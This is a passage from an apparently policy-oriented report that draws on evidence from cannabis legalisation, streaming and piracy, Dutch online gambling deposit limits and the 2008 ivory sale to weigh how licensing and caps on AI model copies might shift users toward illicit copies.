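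Spending provides another measure. Hammond, Hong and colleagues, in *Transitions to legal cannabis markets*, combined an estimate of the number of Canadian users, from a national health survey, with what 5,656 users said they spent at legal and illegal sellers. Business of Cannabis' *How to understand recreational cannabis sales* notes that legal purchases first overtook illicit ones in the third quarter of 2020, in Statistics Canada's estimates of household spending. These estimates depend on buyers knowing whether a seller is legal, and British Columbia's government warns that they may not always know.

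California's estimates start from production. MJBizDaily's *Legal California cannabis production increases by double digits, report says* (2025) summarises a study by the consultancy ERA Economics for the state regulator. Licensed growers produced 1.4 million pounds in 2024 and illicit growers about 11.4 million, while Californians consumed 3.8 million, so most of the illicit crop left the state. Cannabis Business Times' *60% of Cannabis Consumed in California Comes From Unregulated Market* implies that licensed growers supply about 40 per cent of what Californians consume. Their share of what the state grows is only 11 per cent because so much of the illicit crop is consumed elsewhere.

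The production estimate is very uncertain. Business of Cannabis' *California's Legal Cannabis Market Achieves Marginal Growth* gives a range of 7 million to 16.3 million pounds for the illicit crop, and the study's author told a legislative hearing that the data were incomplete. Even the low figure would leave licensed growers with a sixth of production. Licensed Californian growers can't win over customers in other states, some of which still prohibit recreational sales.

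In Uruguay, Ramírez and colleagues asked adult users where they most often got cannabis. A legal source was named by 37.4 per cent, up from 27.3 per cent in 2018. More than half of this group relied on other people sharing legally obtained cannabis with them, which the law allows. Another 29.7 per cent relied on Uruguayan cannabis from outside the legal system, such as that of unregistered home growers, and 19.4 per cent on traffickers.

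These percentages count people, so someone who smokes twice a year counts as much as a daily user, though the figures are often quoted as shares of the market. The Secretaría Nacional de Drogas' *VIII Encuesta Nacional sobre Consumo de Drogas en Población General* (2024) reports that frequent users are more likely to use legal sources, so the legal share of the amount consumed is probably above 37 per cent.

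### Shops, prices and potency

Canada's legal share grew as shops spread across the country, and legal storefronts have been the most common source since 2019. Legal sellers have also kept prices down. Recreational cannabis prices fell 1.1 per cent over the year to March 2025, while alcohol prices rose, according to Highly Capitalized's *Cannabis Sales Climb as Alcohol Purchases Slip, Statistics Canada Reports*. Because shops spread while prices stayed low, the national figures can't show how much each contributed to the growth in legal share.

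In California, licensed firms have higher costs than their illicit competitors. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *California Cannabis Market Outlook Executive Summary* (2025) attributes this to taxes, fees and compliance costs, which unlicensed growers avoid. Legal sellers have still sold more by lowering their prices. California NORML's *“Joint” Hearing Held on Condition of California Cannabis Industry* reports that their unit sales rose by 5.2 per cent while their revenue fell by 4.4 per cent and the number of licences fell by 18 per cent.

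*A decade of regulated Cannabis Social Clubs in Uruguay* (Pardal, Queirolo and colleagues, 2026) found that the country's clubs attract members with a wider choice of products, even though they tend to charge more than pharmacies. Pharmacies originally sold only two varieties, neither with more than 9 per cent THC, the main intoxicating ingredient. The government approved a variety with up to 15 per cent in 2022 and another with up to 20 per cent in late 2024.

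Customers moved to the strongest variety almost at once, although it costs about a quarter more than the cheapest. The strongest variety made up 75 per cent of pharmacy sales in 2025, according to Newsweed's *From pharmacies to clubs, Uruguay's legal cannabis market expands*, while the two original varieties together made up 4 per cent. Total pharmacy sales rose by more than a tonne, to 4,290 kilograms. Better access probably explains some of the increase, because the number of pharmacies selling cannabis rose from 40 to 55 that year.

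Uruguay competed with dealers partly by making its legal cannabis stronger. Cannabis with more THC may do more harm per gram, so displacing dealers this way may cause harm that the illicit market share doesn't measure.

### Who stays off Uruguay's register?

By December 2023, more than six years after pharmacy sales began in Uruguay, 90,413 people had registered, which Ramírez and colleagues put at 41 per cent of adult users. Green reports that a later government evaluation raised the figure to 46.7 per cent. *Conceptualizing cannabis grey markets* (Repetto, Queirolo and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence that some users avoid the register because they have to give their address, and a fingerprint at each pharmacy purchase, and do not trust the government to protect their data.

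Other people may find registration too much trouble. Ramírez and colleagues asked unregistered users which legal route they would choose if they registered. Only 16 per cent rejected all three, including 19 per cent of people who used cannabis a few times a year and 11 per cent of weekly and daily users. The researchers did not ask whether these users intended to register, so the answers can't show how many would join under easier rules.

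Distance and income also limit access to legal cannabis in Uruguay. In 2025, pharmacies sold it in only 13 of the country's 19 departments. In separate research based on interviews and a survey of more than 400 frequent users, Repetto, Queirolo and colleagues reported that legal cannabis fails to reach less urban areas and poorer users. Uruguay has roughly one participating pharmacy for every 60,000 residents, while Canada has about one cannabis retailer for every 13,000. The lack of a register alone therefore can't explain Canada's higher legal share.

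The caps probably exclude fewer people than the register does. Pharmacy sales in 2025 averaged about 51 grams for each of the 83,567 registered buyers, roughly a tenth of the annual limit. Club members received an average of 244 grams, about half their limit. Some heavy users could still reach the cap and buy the rest elsewhere, but most people legally obtain well under the limit.

Not all users outside the legal market still buy from traffickers. The share of users relying mainly on pressed cannabis, a compacted product that traffickers usually bring in from Paraguay, fell from 58 per cent in 2014 to 6.7 per cent in 2024. This exaggerates the traffickers' decline, because they have also started selling Uruguayan cannabis flowers, which were the main source for another 12.7 per cent of users in 2024. The 2014 survey had no separate category for these sales, so the fall in the traffickers'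 share is unknown.

Much of the remaining demand has gone to what Repetto and colleagues call grey markets, in which people illegally distribute legally grown cannabis. They distinguish three groups: growers who share with friends to cover their costs, growers who sell for profit, and people who pass legal cannabis to ordinary drug dealers. All three leak cannabis from the legal market, but only the last group supplies the traffickers whom legalisation was supposed to weaken.

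*How High-Frequency Users Embraced Cannabis Regulation in Uruguay* (2023) compared surveys of heavy users from 2014 and 2017. By 2017, most had switched to the grey market, and users kept buying from dealers even when they had a legal source. Pharmacies only began selling cannabis in July 2017, so the second survey came too early to judge the complete system.

The number of registered home growers in Uruguay fell to 10,392 in 2025, but the regulator, IRCCA, estimates that the actual number of home growers is closer to 13,000, because people do not necessarily stop growing when their registration expires. An AI register could also undercount if operators kept copies running after their entries expired.

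### Did more people use cannabis?

Ramírez and colleagues report that the proportions of Uruguayan users with frequent or problem use have been stable since 2011. But the number of users has grown. Multiplying their percentages together gives the proportion of the whole population aged 15 to 65:

| Year | Used in the past year | Users who used weekly or daily | Population using weekly or daily | Population with signs of problem use |
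|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 8.3% | 35.7% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 2014 | 9.3% | 34.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 2018 | 14.6% | 30.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 2024 | 12.3% | 34.0% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Between 2014, when the first legal routes opened, and 2024, frequent and problem use both became about a third more common, even as the illicit share fell.

It is much harder to say how much of the increase legalisation caused. Past-year use had already risen from 1.4 per cent in 2001 to 9.3 per cent in 2014, before there was much legal cannabis to buy. Use then rose faster for four years and stopped rising after 2018, even as pharmacy sales grew. The national survey has no comparison group to show what would have happened without the law.

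Studies of adolescents have comparison groups, and they mostly find that legalisation had little effect. *Does recreational cannabis legalization change cannabis use patterns?* (2022) compared changes in cannabis use among secondary school students in Uruguay and Chile, using surveys of 204,730 students between 2007 and 2018. Use in Uruguay fell relative to Chile after legalisation. Frequent use among Uruguayan students aged 18 to 21 rose by 4.5 percentage points in 2014, but the increase did not last.

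The comparison with Chile matters because Uruguay's figures look worse on their own. *Global health. The current scenario and future perspectives* reports that past-year cannabis use among Uruguayan students rose from 12 per cent in 2011 to 19.8 per cent in 2016, then levelled off. Most of that rise came after the law passed but before pharmacies sold any cannabis.

Laqueur, Rivera-Aguirre and colleagues (2020) compared Uruguay with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other places that resembled Uruguay before the law. They found no evidence of an effect on adolescents' use, although 58 per cent of students thought cannabis was available to them, against a predicted 51 per cent. In the national survey, the proportion of 15- to 17-year-olds who had ever tried cannabis fell from 20.4 per cent in 2018 to 8.8 per cent in 2024.

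The North American evidence on adolescents is mixed. *The Impact of Recreational Cannabis Legalization on Cannabis Use and Associated Outcomes*, a systematic review, found inconsistent results across ten studies. In one, more young people started using cannabis in states with recreational legalisation than in all other states taken together, but not more than in states that had legalised only medical use. Anderson, Rees and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Marijuana Legalization With Marijuana Use Among US High School Students*, cite an earlier finding that recreational laws were associated with 8 per cent lower odds of use, but caution that it relied on before-and-after data from only seven states.

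In 2024, 41 per cent of Canadians aged 16 to 19 had used cannabis in the past year, about the same as in earlier surveys. About a quarter of Canadian users reported daily or near-daily use, a share that has been stable since 2018. As in Uruguay, the number of users has grown, so there are more heavy users. The Institut de la statistique du Québec's *Québec Cannabis Survey 2025* found that 17 per cent of people in the province had used cannabis in the past year, up from 14 per cent in 2018. Pollara's national poll *Seven years later* (2025) found that use had been steady since 2023, so the growth may be ending.

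The studies of adolescents give little support to the fear that legalisation leads many teenagers to use cannabis. In the general population surveys, however, heavy use has grown in Uruguay and apparently in Canada. Legalisation may be part of the reason, but these surveys cannot separate its effect from existing trends. Changing attitudes could also have led people both to use more cannabis and to accept legalisation, and may have made them more willing to admit their use to an interviewer.

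### Businesses that gain from growth

Legalisation creates businesses that earn more when people consume more. Canadians bought C$5.5 billion of legal cannabis in the year to March 2025, 6.1 per cent more than the year before, according to Statistics Canada's *Alcohol and cannabis sales in Canada, April 2024 to March 2025* (2026). Some of those sales replaced illicit ones and some may be new consumption, but a shop makes the same profit on either. Governments also benefit, and their cannabis revenue rose by 11.5 per cent that year, to C$2.5 billion.

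Provinces with more commercial systems sell more. Legal sales came to C$105 per person of legal age in Québec, where only a public corporation may sell recreational cannabis, and C$250 in Alberta, which allows private shops. Private sellers may not account for the whole difference, since the provinces also differ in minimum age, illicit markets and probably residents' taste for cannabis.

Uruguay's legal industry is much smaller. *Market Revenues and Economic Opportunities in the Legal Cannabis Market in Uruguay* (Rychert, Pardal and Queirolo, 2025) estimated annual revenues of US$8 million to US$17.7 million for the clubs, at most US$4.8 million for licensed producers and at most US$2.2 million for pharmacy sales. Per person, that is less than a tenth of Canada's legal market. Uruguayan firms therefore have less money for lobbying and less to gain from it.

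The illegal market gives businesses a respectable argument for expansion. Green, writing for an organiser of cannabis trade conferences, concludes that Uruguay needs to offer consumers more options to make further progress against illegal sellers. He may be right, given how popular the stronger varieties have been. But more options would also increase legal sales, and a regulator can't easily tell in advance how many of the new sales would replace illegal ones.

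Established firms also want the authorities to pursue their unlicensed competitors. The GreenState opinion piece *California's cannabis market* accuses illicit manufacturers of buying surplus cannabis from licensed growers and selling products made from it as hemp. Its evidence is that taxable sales fell while licensed production rose, though falling prices could explain at least part of that gap.

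Firms that sell AI agents would probably have a similar interest in growth. A company that charges for computing time earns more each time an agent starts a sub-agent, and it can design the agent to do so readily. There is a physical limit to how much cannabis people can use, but a customer can keep adding copies of an agent as long as the copies earn more than they cost. If regulators set a cap, the companies closest to it would gain the most from raising it.

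The incentive depends on how the company charges. Under a flat monthly fee, extra copies use computing power without bringing in revenue, so the provider has a reason to restrict them. A regulator worried about expansion could therefore consider pricing as well as the cap.

Licensed AI firms would also have reason to support enforcement against illicit copies, which compete with their own. They could help reduce the illicit share while lobbying for a higher cap, which they might defend as a way to attract the remaining illicit users. As with stronger cannabis in Uruguay, they could also ask to relax their models' safeguards, arguing that customers would otherwise choose an illicit model with none.

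## Legal streaming and online piracy

Films, music and software, like AI models but unlike cannabis and methadone, can be copied for almost nothing. Record companies and film studios at first tried mainly to suppress illegal copying, and later also licensed their work to services such as Spotify and Netflix. Legal services have suddenly appeared or vanished several times, so economists can measure substitution between legal and illegal sources more directly than they can for cannabis.

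### Why people pay for what they can get free

Piracy is free, but as Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues point out in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (2010), users have to learn how file-sharing software works, may feel guilty or fear punishment, and may end up with a worse copy. A legal service can attract these users by being easier to use, even if it charges.

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015), in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, use a simple model to explain a further advantage of subscriptions. A person pirates a song if the song is worth the trouble to them and they would rather go to that trouble than pay the shop price. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener wants 30 songs a month, values each at 60 cents and would pay up to 50 cents a song to avoid the trouble of pirating it. If songs sell for a dollar each, this listener buys none and pirates all 30, for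 a net gain of $3. A $10 subscription to the same songs, worth $18 in total, brings a net gain of $8, so the listener subscribes.

Streaming also keeps the file on the seller's servers. *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (2024), a report from the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO), notes that a download creates a copy on the user's computer, while streaming leaves no fixed file there. A service can therefore withdraw a film from everyone at once or cut off a subscriber who stops paying.

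"Stream-ripping" tools get around this control by extracting the audio from licensed platforms and saving it as a file. They accounted for nearly half of EU visits to pirated music in 2023.

### When a legal service disappears

In 2007 the American television network NBC disagreed with Apple over the price of episodes, and on 1 December its programmes left Apple's iTunes store. Danaher and colleagues tracked piracy through Mininova, a popular index of files for the BitTorrent file-sharing system. They compared NBC's programmes with those of ABC, CBS and Fox, which stayed on iTunes, for two weeks before and after the removal. The removal raised piracy of NBC's programmes by 11.4 per cent, or about 48,000 downloads a day.

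That was about twice as many episodes as people had been buying from iTunes. If former customers had pirated only what they used to buy, the increase could not have exceeded the lost sales. The researchers infer that much of the difficulty of piracy comes at the start, when a person learns the software or overcomes their scruples. After that, pirating another episode takes almost no effort.

After NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy of its programmes fell by a smaller amount that could have been due to chance. A new television season began at the same time, making the comparison less reliable, but the result fits the idea that people who have learned to pirate do not readily return to legal sources.

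The next experiment began in January 2016, when Netflix opened in 130 countries at once. Three weeks later Telkom, the state-owned company that dominates Indonesia's fixed-line internet, blocked it for lacking a permit. In *The Effect of Over-the-Top Media Services on Piracy Search*, Lu, Rajavi and Dinner counted Google searches for pirated copies of about 300 Netflix titles. They compared Indonesia with a synthetic control built from Thailand, Palestine, the Philippines and India. One of the studies of Uruguay's students used the same method.

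Over the next five months, piracy-related searches in Indonesia were 19.7 per cent higher than in the synthetic control. The gap opened because searches fell faster in the places that had Netflix, while Indonesian searches kept declining at about the earlier rate. After local rivals such as iflix entered Indonesia in June 2016, the gap shrank to about 4 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance.

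Searches are only a proxy for viewing, and the statistical evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Depending on the test, the probability of finding an effect this large in a country picked at random was 2 to 10 per cent.

Lu and colleagues also found signs that Netflix encourages some piracy. Although Netflix's own productions had no other legal outlet, the block raised searches for them by only about 6 per cent, against 16 per cent for other titles. This is probably because Netflix's publicity makes people want its original programmes, including people who then pirate them.

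### Spotify, piracy and sales

Aguiar and Waldfogel used Spotify's growth between 2013 and 2015 to study how streaming affects music piracy and sales. For piracy, they compared weekly streams of each country's top 50 songs with BitTorrent downloads of music by 8,000 artists. Artists who were streamed more were also pirated more, probably because popularity drives both. Aguiar and Waldfogel therefore preferred national totals, which showed piracy falling as streaming grew. They estimated that 47 streams displaced one unpaid download and 137 displaced one track sale.

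Streaming therefore took customers from legal shops as well as from pirates. At the payments the researchers assumed, 137 streams earned the industry about 96 cents, slightly more than the 82 cents it lost on the sale. The published version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (2018), covers several streaming services together because their effects could not be separated in the data. It again finds that streaming displaces piracy and leaves revenue roughly unchanged, with a much lower payment per stream. Both versions assume that nothing else changed demand for music as streaming grew, which is hard to verify.

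### Offering a legal service to pirates

A randomised trial gives a less encouraging result. In *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy*, Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith (2021) worked with a telecommunications company to study households that had used BitTorrent. The company gave some of them a free bundle of ten film and television channels for 45 days. These households could watch programmes for a week after broadcast, so the bundle worked somewhat like a streaming service.

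The households watched 4.6 per cent more television but were no less likely to use BitTorrent. Even where the bundle perfectly matched a household's tastes, its estimated likelihood of using BitTorrent fell by only 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that these households would pay at most $3.25 a month for a catalogue as large as Netflix's in the United States.

The difference from the NBC result makes sense if the hardest part of piracy is getting started. Some of NBC's iTunes customers had not yet learned to pirate, while every household in the trial already knew how. A legal service may be better at keeping its customers from starting to pirate than at winning over people who already do.

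### Did people watch and listen to more?

Total listening and viewing are hard to measure because the main piracy data are counts of website visits, and one visit may mean a single song or a whole collection. The experiments suggest that the effect of legal supply on the total depends on the price. When NBC left iTunes, people pirated about two extra episodes for each one they stopped buying, so they obtained more episodes overall. iTunes had kept the total down by charging for every episode.

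A subscription removes that restraint, because another song or film costs the subscriber nothing. The free channels in the trial increased television viewing without clearly reducing piracy, so total viewing seems to have grown. But Oh, Wallsten and Lovin analysed the online activity of 19,764 American households in 2016 and 2017 and concluded that pirated video displaced legal streaming roughly one for one, which implies little change in total viewing. The Spotify estimates do not establish whether total listening grew either, since someone might play a pirated song 47 times. Streaming probably increased total listening, but these studies do not show by how much.

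### Piracy since 2020

European piracy of television, film and music roughly halved in three years. It fell by 20 per cent in 2018, 6 per cent in 2019 and 34 per cent in 2020, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EUIPO publishes report on Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*. EUIPO found that piracy then grew until the end of 2021 and levelled off. In 2023 the average internet user in the EU accessed pirated television, film and music about 6.6 times a month, up from 5.9 in 2020, although the two figures come from separate editions of the research and may not be fully comparable. Including publications and software, the 2023 total was 10.2 times a month. *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026) gives an equivalent total of 9.2 for 2024.

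Worldwide figures come from MUSO, a company that sells anti-piracy services. MUSO's *Unlicensed Demand Report* (2023) counted more than 219 billion visits to pirate sites in 2022. The total rose to about 229 billion in 2023 and fell to 216.3 billion in 2024, according to MUSO's *What 216 Billion Visits to Piracy Sites Reveal About Global Media*. In 2025 it fell by another 14.2 per cent, to 185.6 billion, so the rise after 2020 has itself reversed. MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026) breaks down the latest fall:

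| Content | Visits in 2024 (billions) | Visits in 2025 (billions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 96.8 | 83.4 | −13.8% |
| Publishing | 66.4 | 65.8 | −0.9% |
| Film | 24.3 | 16.8 | −30.9% |
| Software | 14.9 | 11.2 | −24.5% |
| Music | 14.0 | 8.4 | −40.3% |

The European and worldwide figures are not independent, because EUIPO buys its data from MUSO, as TorrentFreak's *EU Research Links Youth Unemployment and Income Inequality to More Piracy* explains. MUSO also leaves out illegal subscription television, which people watch through special boxes or apps. EUIPO has no data on how much they watch, but visits to the sign-up sites rose by 10 per cent in 2023. Some of the apparent decline in piracy could therefore be a move to these services.

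### Split catalogues and higher prices

A popular explanation for the return of piracy is that film and television companies made the legal offer worse by dividing their programmes among rival services, so a viewer who once needed one subscription might now need several. The timing partly fits this explanation. TorrentFreak's *Europol Predicts Drop in Online Piracy* notes that Disney+ and HBO Max had not yet reached Europe in early 2020, and European piracy began rising the following year. EUIPO also found less television piracy where people had more channels, and less film piracy where more people knew about legal services.

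But other kinds of piracy do not fit this explanation. Rival music services offer much the same songs, yet music piracy partly rebounded between 2021 and 2023. Television piracy fell in 2025 even though MUSO still describes the catalogues as fragmented. Manga accounts for nearly three-quarters of publishing piracy, and MUSO attributes its popularity among pirates to official translations that arrive late or not at all. The Hollywood strikes of 2023 also left fewer new films to pirate in 2025, so better legal access cannot explain all of the fall in film piracy.

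The evidence on price is weaker. *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith, 2026) cites an EU survey in which 43 per cent of people who used illegal sources said lower prices might lead them to stop. Those answers may not predict behaviour, since the households in the trial mostly kept using BitTorrent even when the legal alternative was free. EUIPO's analysis of television piracy measures the legal offer by the number of channels, so it does not show how price rises affect piracy.

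The split-catalogue explanation probably fits live sport best, since following one team can require several subscriptions. Sport's share of television piracy rose from 10.3 to 11.6 per cent in 2025, but television piracy as a whole shrank, so visits to pirated sport fell slightly, from about 10 billion to 9.7 billion. Bloomberg (2026), however, reports that Yield Sec, another analytics firm, counted 1.6 billion views at the ten largest sports piracy sites in the first half of 2025, significantly more than a year earlier.

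### How much did blocking contribute?

Governments also tried to make piracy harder while streaming grew. British courts ordered internet providers to block pirate sites in several rounds. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examined three of them. The blocks covered almost all British users, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They instead tested whether heavy users of the blocked sites changed their behaviour more than light users and non-users.

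The 2012 block of The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site, did not increase legal viewing. Its users switched to other pirate sites or got around the block with virtual private networks. Blocking 19 sites together in 2013 and another 53 in 2014 reduced total piracy and increased affected users' use of paid streaming by 7 to 12 per cent. With so many sites blocked, fewer people already knew another one they trusted. Smith's *Website Blocking Revisited* reports that after the 2014 round, piracy fell by 22 per cent among affected users and 16 per cent among all users.

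Marcus and colleagues report smaller increases in legal viewing, of 3 to 8 per cent, after similar blocks in India and Brazil. They found no reliable estimate of how long such effects last. Several researchers in this field work with a Carnegie Mellon centre that accepts gifts from the film industry. Danaher says in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds.

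Nobody can say exactly how much of the long decline in piracy is due to better services and how much to tougher enforcement. Their short-term effects on piracy are similar, at roughly 11 to 20 per cent for a legal service and 16 to 22 per cent for blocking many sites at once. They also depend on each other, because a block can send people to a legal service only if they have one worth using. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* reports on another blocking study, in a country where few people used services such as Netflix, and includes the researchers' caution that more legal options might have changed their results.

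### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Using a hosted AI model is like streaming a film, because the provider keeps the weights, while downloading an open-weight model is more like downloading the film, since the user keeps the file. Ordinary software may be the closest precedent. MUSO attributes part of the fall in software piracy to the move to cloud subscriptions, which give people less opportunity to pirate.

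Users can also do something roughly equivalent to stream-ripping with a hosted model, by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. The imitation may be weaker than the original, but the provider cannot revoke access to it.

Whether hosting can replace a local copy depends on why someone wants one:

| Reason for running a local copy | Could a hosted service satisfy it? |
|---|---|
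| Cost | Usually, because customers share the provider's hardware. Heavy users who already own suitable machines may still pay less locally. |
| Privacy | Partly. A provider can promise not to keep or read the data, but the data still leave the user's machine. |
| No restrictions | Sometimes. A provider could relax its safeguards for vetted security researchers, but not for criminals. |
| No outside control | No. The provider can always change the model or withdraw it. |

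It is unclear how many users have each reason. Privacy may be the easiest to accommodate, since a provider could install a sealed machine on the customer's premises that runs the model without revealing its weights. Independence is harder to accommodate because it conflicts with the purpose of the licence. Regulators would prefer hosted copies because somebody can switch them off, but some users want a local copy to prevent that. They may have good reasons. For example, a hospital that has thoroughly tested one version of a model may not want the provider to replace it.

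The piracy evidence suggests that a licensed channel would work best if it opened before many people had learned to run illicit copies. That may already be difficult, because many people lawfully run open-weight models today. If a new law made their copies illicit, these people, much like the BitTorrent households, would know how to keep running them and have little reason to pay for a substitute.

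Enforcement would also be harder than it is for films. Closing one site that distributes model weights would probably achieve as little as blocking The Pirate Bay did. Closing many sites would stop only new downloads. Film pirates usually want something new to watch and have to keep coming back, but someone who already has a capable model can use it for years without visiting a download site again.

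A licensed service that raised its prices or tightened its safeguards could therefore lose customers permanently. They would learn to run models themselves, as NBC's customers learned to pirate, and would still have the weights they had downloaded if the service later made a better offer. A cap on copies could have the same effect even if price and quality stayed the same. Licensed providers that reached the cap would have to turn customers away, and some of them would look for an illicit copy.

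## Capped online gambling and the 2008 ivory sale

The Dutch online gambling market is a useful test of whether a cap sends customers to illegal suppliers. The Netherlands licensed online casinos and betting sites in 2021 and limited customers' deposits three years later. It has regularly estimated the share of online gambling that takes place on licensed sites, which regulators call "channelisation", and the remainder is the illicit share.

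A one-off sale of stockpiled ivory in 2008 may show another weakness of licensing. Critics argue that the legal ivory made poached ivory easier to sell because buyers and inspectors could not tell the two apart.

### The Dutch deposit limits

The licensed market opened on 1 October 2021. By mid-2024 the regulator, Kansspelautoriteit, estimated that 95 per cent of online players used licensed sites. A year earlier, it had found that the high share was largely due to new players. Licensing had therefore considerably expanded online gambling, and the high share did not mean that most customers of illegal sites had switched.

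The government tightened the rules in October 2024. According to Kansspelautoriteit's *Measurement of effect on online gambling* (2026), players must now contact the operator before setting a monthly deposit limit above €350, or €150 if they are under 24. A second rule sets a soft cap on net deposits (money paid in minus money withdrawn), which players can exceed if they share details of their income with the operator. Blask's *Netherlands* gives the cap as €700 a month for most adults, and Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling* notes that it applies to each account separately.

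The average monthly loss per account on licensed sites fell from €116 in the eight months before the change to €80 in the eight months after it, according to Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling regulator reports positive results from player loss limits*. The share of players over 24 who deposited more than the limits fell from 9.7 to 2.2 per cent. Kansspelautoriteit reported that licensed operators' revenue (stakes minus winnings) fell by 14 per cent, from €697 million to €600 million in the first half of 2025. It attributed the fall to the new rules.

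Some players seem to have got around the limits by opening more accounts. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026) estimates that the average player used 2.8 licensed sites in late 2024 and 3.2 a year later. During 2025 the monthly loss per account fell from €77 to €73, but the monthly loss per player rose from €117 to €124. That was well below the €160 a month that players lost in the first half of 2024. Chambers' *Gaming Law 2025* (2025) reports that the government has proposed closing the loophole with a single deposit limit across all operators, which players could raise after an affordability test.

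These averages could have fallen even if the people who stayed on licensed sites lost as much as before. If 99 players each lose €100 a month and one loses €6,100, the average loss is €160. If the heaviest loser then moves to an illegal site, the average falls to €100 although nobody has cut back. The Dutch figures compare all licensed players before and after the change, so they combine the effects of players cutting back and heavy losers leaving. Cutting back probably explains part of the fall, since the new rules made high limits harder to set, but the published averages do not show how much.

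### Counting players and counting money

Kansspelautoriteit measures channelisation by players and by money, and the results are very different. In the second half of 2025, about 480,000 people a month gambled only on licensed sites, 30,000 only on illegal sites and 20,000 on both. Channelisation by players was therefore 91 or 95 per cent, depending on whether people who used both count as licensed players. Licensed sites took only 53 per cent of the money.

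The obvious explanation is that people on illegal sites lose more, about nine times as much per person each month as people on licensed sites if the figures are taken at face value. Some may have been heavy gamblers who left licensed sites because of the limits. Others may lose heavily because illegal sites do little to stop them. Illegal sites also attract people whom licensed sites have to turn away. By January 2026, 111,534 people were on Cruks, the national exclusion register, most at their own request, and a higher deposit limit would not let them back onto licensed sites.

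The gap may also be partly a measurement error, because the two estimates use unrelated data. Player numbers come from software on the devices of about 6,000 volunteers. Only 300 of them gamble online, so the estimate for illegal sites is based on a few dozen people at most. The money estimate is based on how often people search for each site on Google. In 2024 and 2025, searches for three illegal operators rose and fell so sharply that Kansspelautoriteit suspected manipulation and removed them from the calculation.

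The regulator has since revised its estimates of the licensed share of money several times:

| Publication | Licensed share of money |
|---|---|
| InterGame, on the regulator's report of spring 2025 | 50% |
| Kansspelautoriteit (2026), annual report for 2025 | Fell from 51% to 49% |
| Kansspelautoriteit, spring 2026 | 56% in early 2025, 53% in late 2025 |
| Evans (2026), in *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* | 54% in 2024, 59% in 2025 |

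Most of the apparent collapse in the licensed market after the limits arrived must come from a change in method. An estimate from mid-2024 put the licensed share of money at 87 per cent, while the latest estimate for the whole of 2024 is 54 per cent. The limits applied for only the last three months of that year. Licensed sites could not have taken 87 per cent of the money for nine months and averaged 54 per cent over twelve unless gambling on illegal sites had surged in the last three.

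The latest figures suggest that illegal revenue fell. Licensed revenue fell between 2024 and 2025, so if the licensed share rose from 54 to 59 per cent, illegal revenue must have fallen faster. But the spring report had found steady growth in illegal revenue, so it is unclear whether illegal sites gained or lost business in the first full year of the limits.

### Limits, taxes and advertising

Taxes and advertising rules changed as well as the limits. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026) records that the gambling tax rose from 30.5 to 34.2 per cent of operators' revenue in January 2025 and to 37.8 per cent in January 2026. Operators may pass a tax on to customers through smaller bonuses or worse odds, which makes illegal sites more attractive. The government also banned untargeted gambling advertising, such as television commercials and billboards, in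 July 2023, and sports sponsorship in July 2025. Illegal operators ignore such bans, and players who see less licensed advertising may find it harder to tell which sites are legal.

The timing suggests that the limits caused most of the initial fall in licensed revenue. Losses per account began to fall with the new rules in October 2024, three months before the first tax rise. *Effecten op de kansspelmarkt*, a 2025 official report on the tax, also attributes the drop in licensed revenue and in very high losses to the October rules. It finds little change in the licensed share of players after the tax rose. Licensed online revenue later recovered despite the second tax rise. Evans reports that it rose by about 11 per cent in the first half of 2026, to roughly €670 million, although the men's football World Cup may have contributed.

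Kansspelautoriteit itself says that players may be leaving licensed sites to avoid the new rules. In the spring report, the growth in illegal play came mainly from people who gamble only on illegal sites. Accounts losing more than €1,000 a month have also provided a shrinking share of licensed revenue since October 2024. Both findings are consistent with heavy gamblers leaving, but the second would also occur if they stayed and obeyed the limits. Researchers would need to follow the same people across licensed and illegal sites to tell which happened, and the panel contains too few gamblers for that.

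Weak enforcement makes it easier for customers to leave for illegal sites. The regulator hardly ever collects its fines on illegal operators, according to its chairman (Tupikova, 2026, *KSA Works on an EU White List With Google and Holds Fines*). A cap might drive away fewer customers in a country that could close illegal sites.

Sweden opened its licensed market in January 2019 and temporarily capped deposits at online casinos during the pandemic. From July 2020 until November 2021, the limit was 5,000 kronor a week, roughly €500. It applied separately at each casino, so players could evade it in the same way as the Dutch one. The Swedish regulator, Spelinspektionen, estimated channelisation at about 85 per cent in 2024, well above the Dutch share of money. Sweden no longer had the cap by then, but it also taxed licensed gambling at 22 per cent or less and estimated channelisation by a different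 method, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of caps alone.

### The 2008 ivory sale

CITES member countries voted in 1989 to ban the international ivory trade under the convention, which covers trade in endangered species. In 2008 they allowed Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe to sell about 102 tonnes from government stockpiles to China and Japan. The ivory came from sources such as natural deaths and official culls, and ivory seized from smugglers could not be sold. Supporters hoped the legal ivory would undercut poachers and pay for conservation.

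China had a registration scheme for the ivory it bought. Only licensed factories could carve it, and only licensed shops could sell it. Carved items above a minimum weight came with a photo identity card. The government released the stock slowly, at about five tonnes a year.

Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar tested the sale's effect in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (2016). They used data from a CITES programme in which rangers at sites across Africa and Asia record dead elephants and judge how each one died. The programme's main measure is PIKE, the proportion of illegally killed elephants:

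PIKE = elephants killed illegally ÷ all dead elephants found

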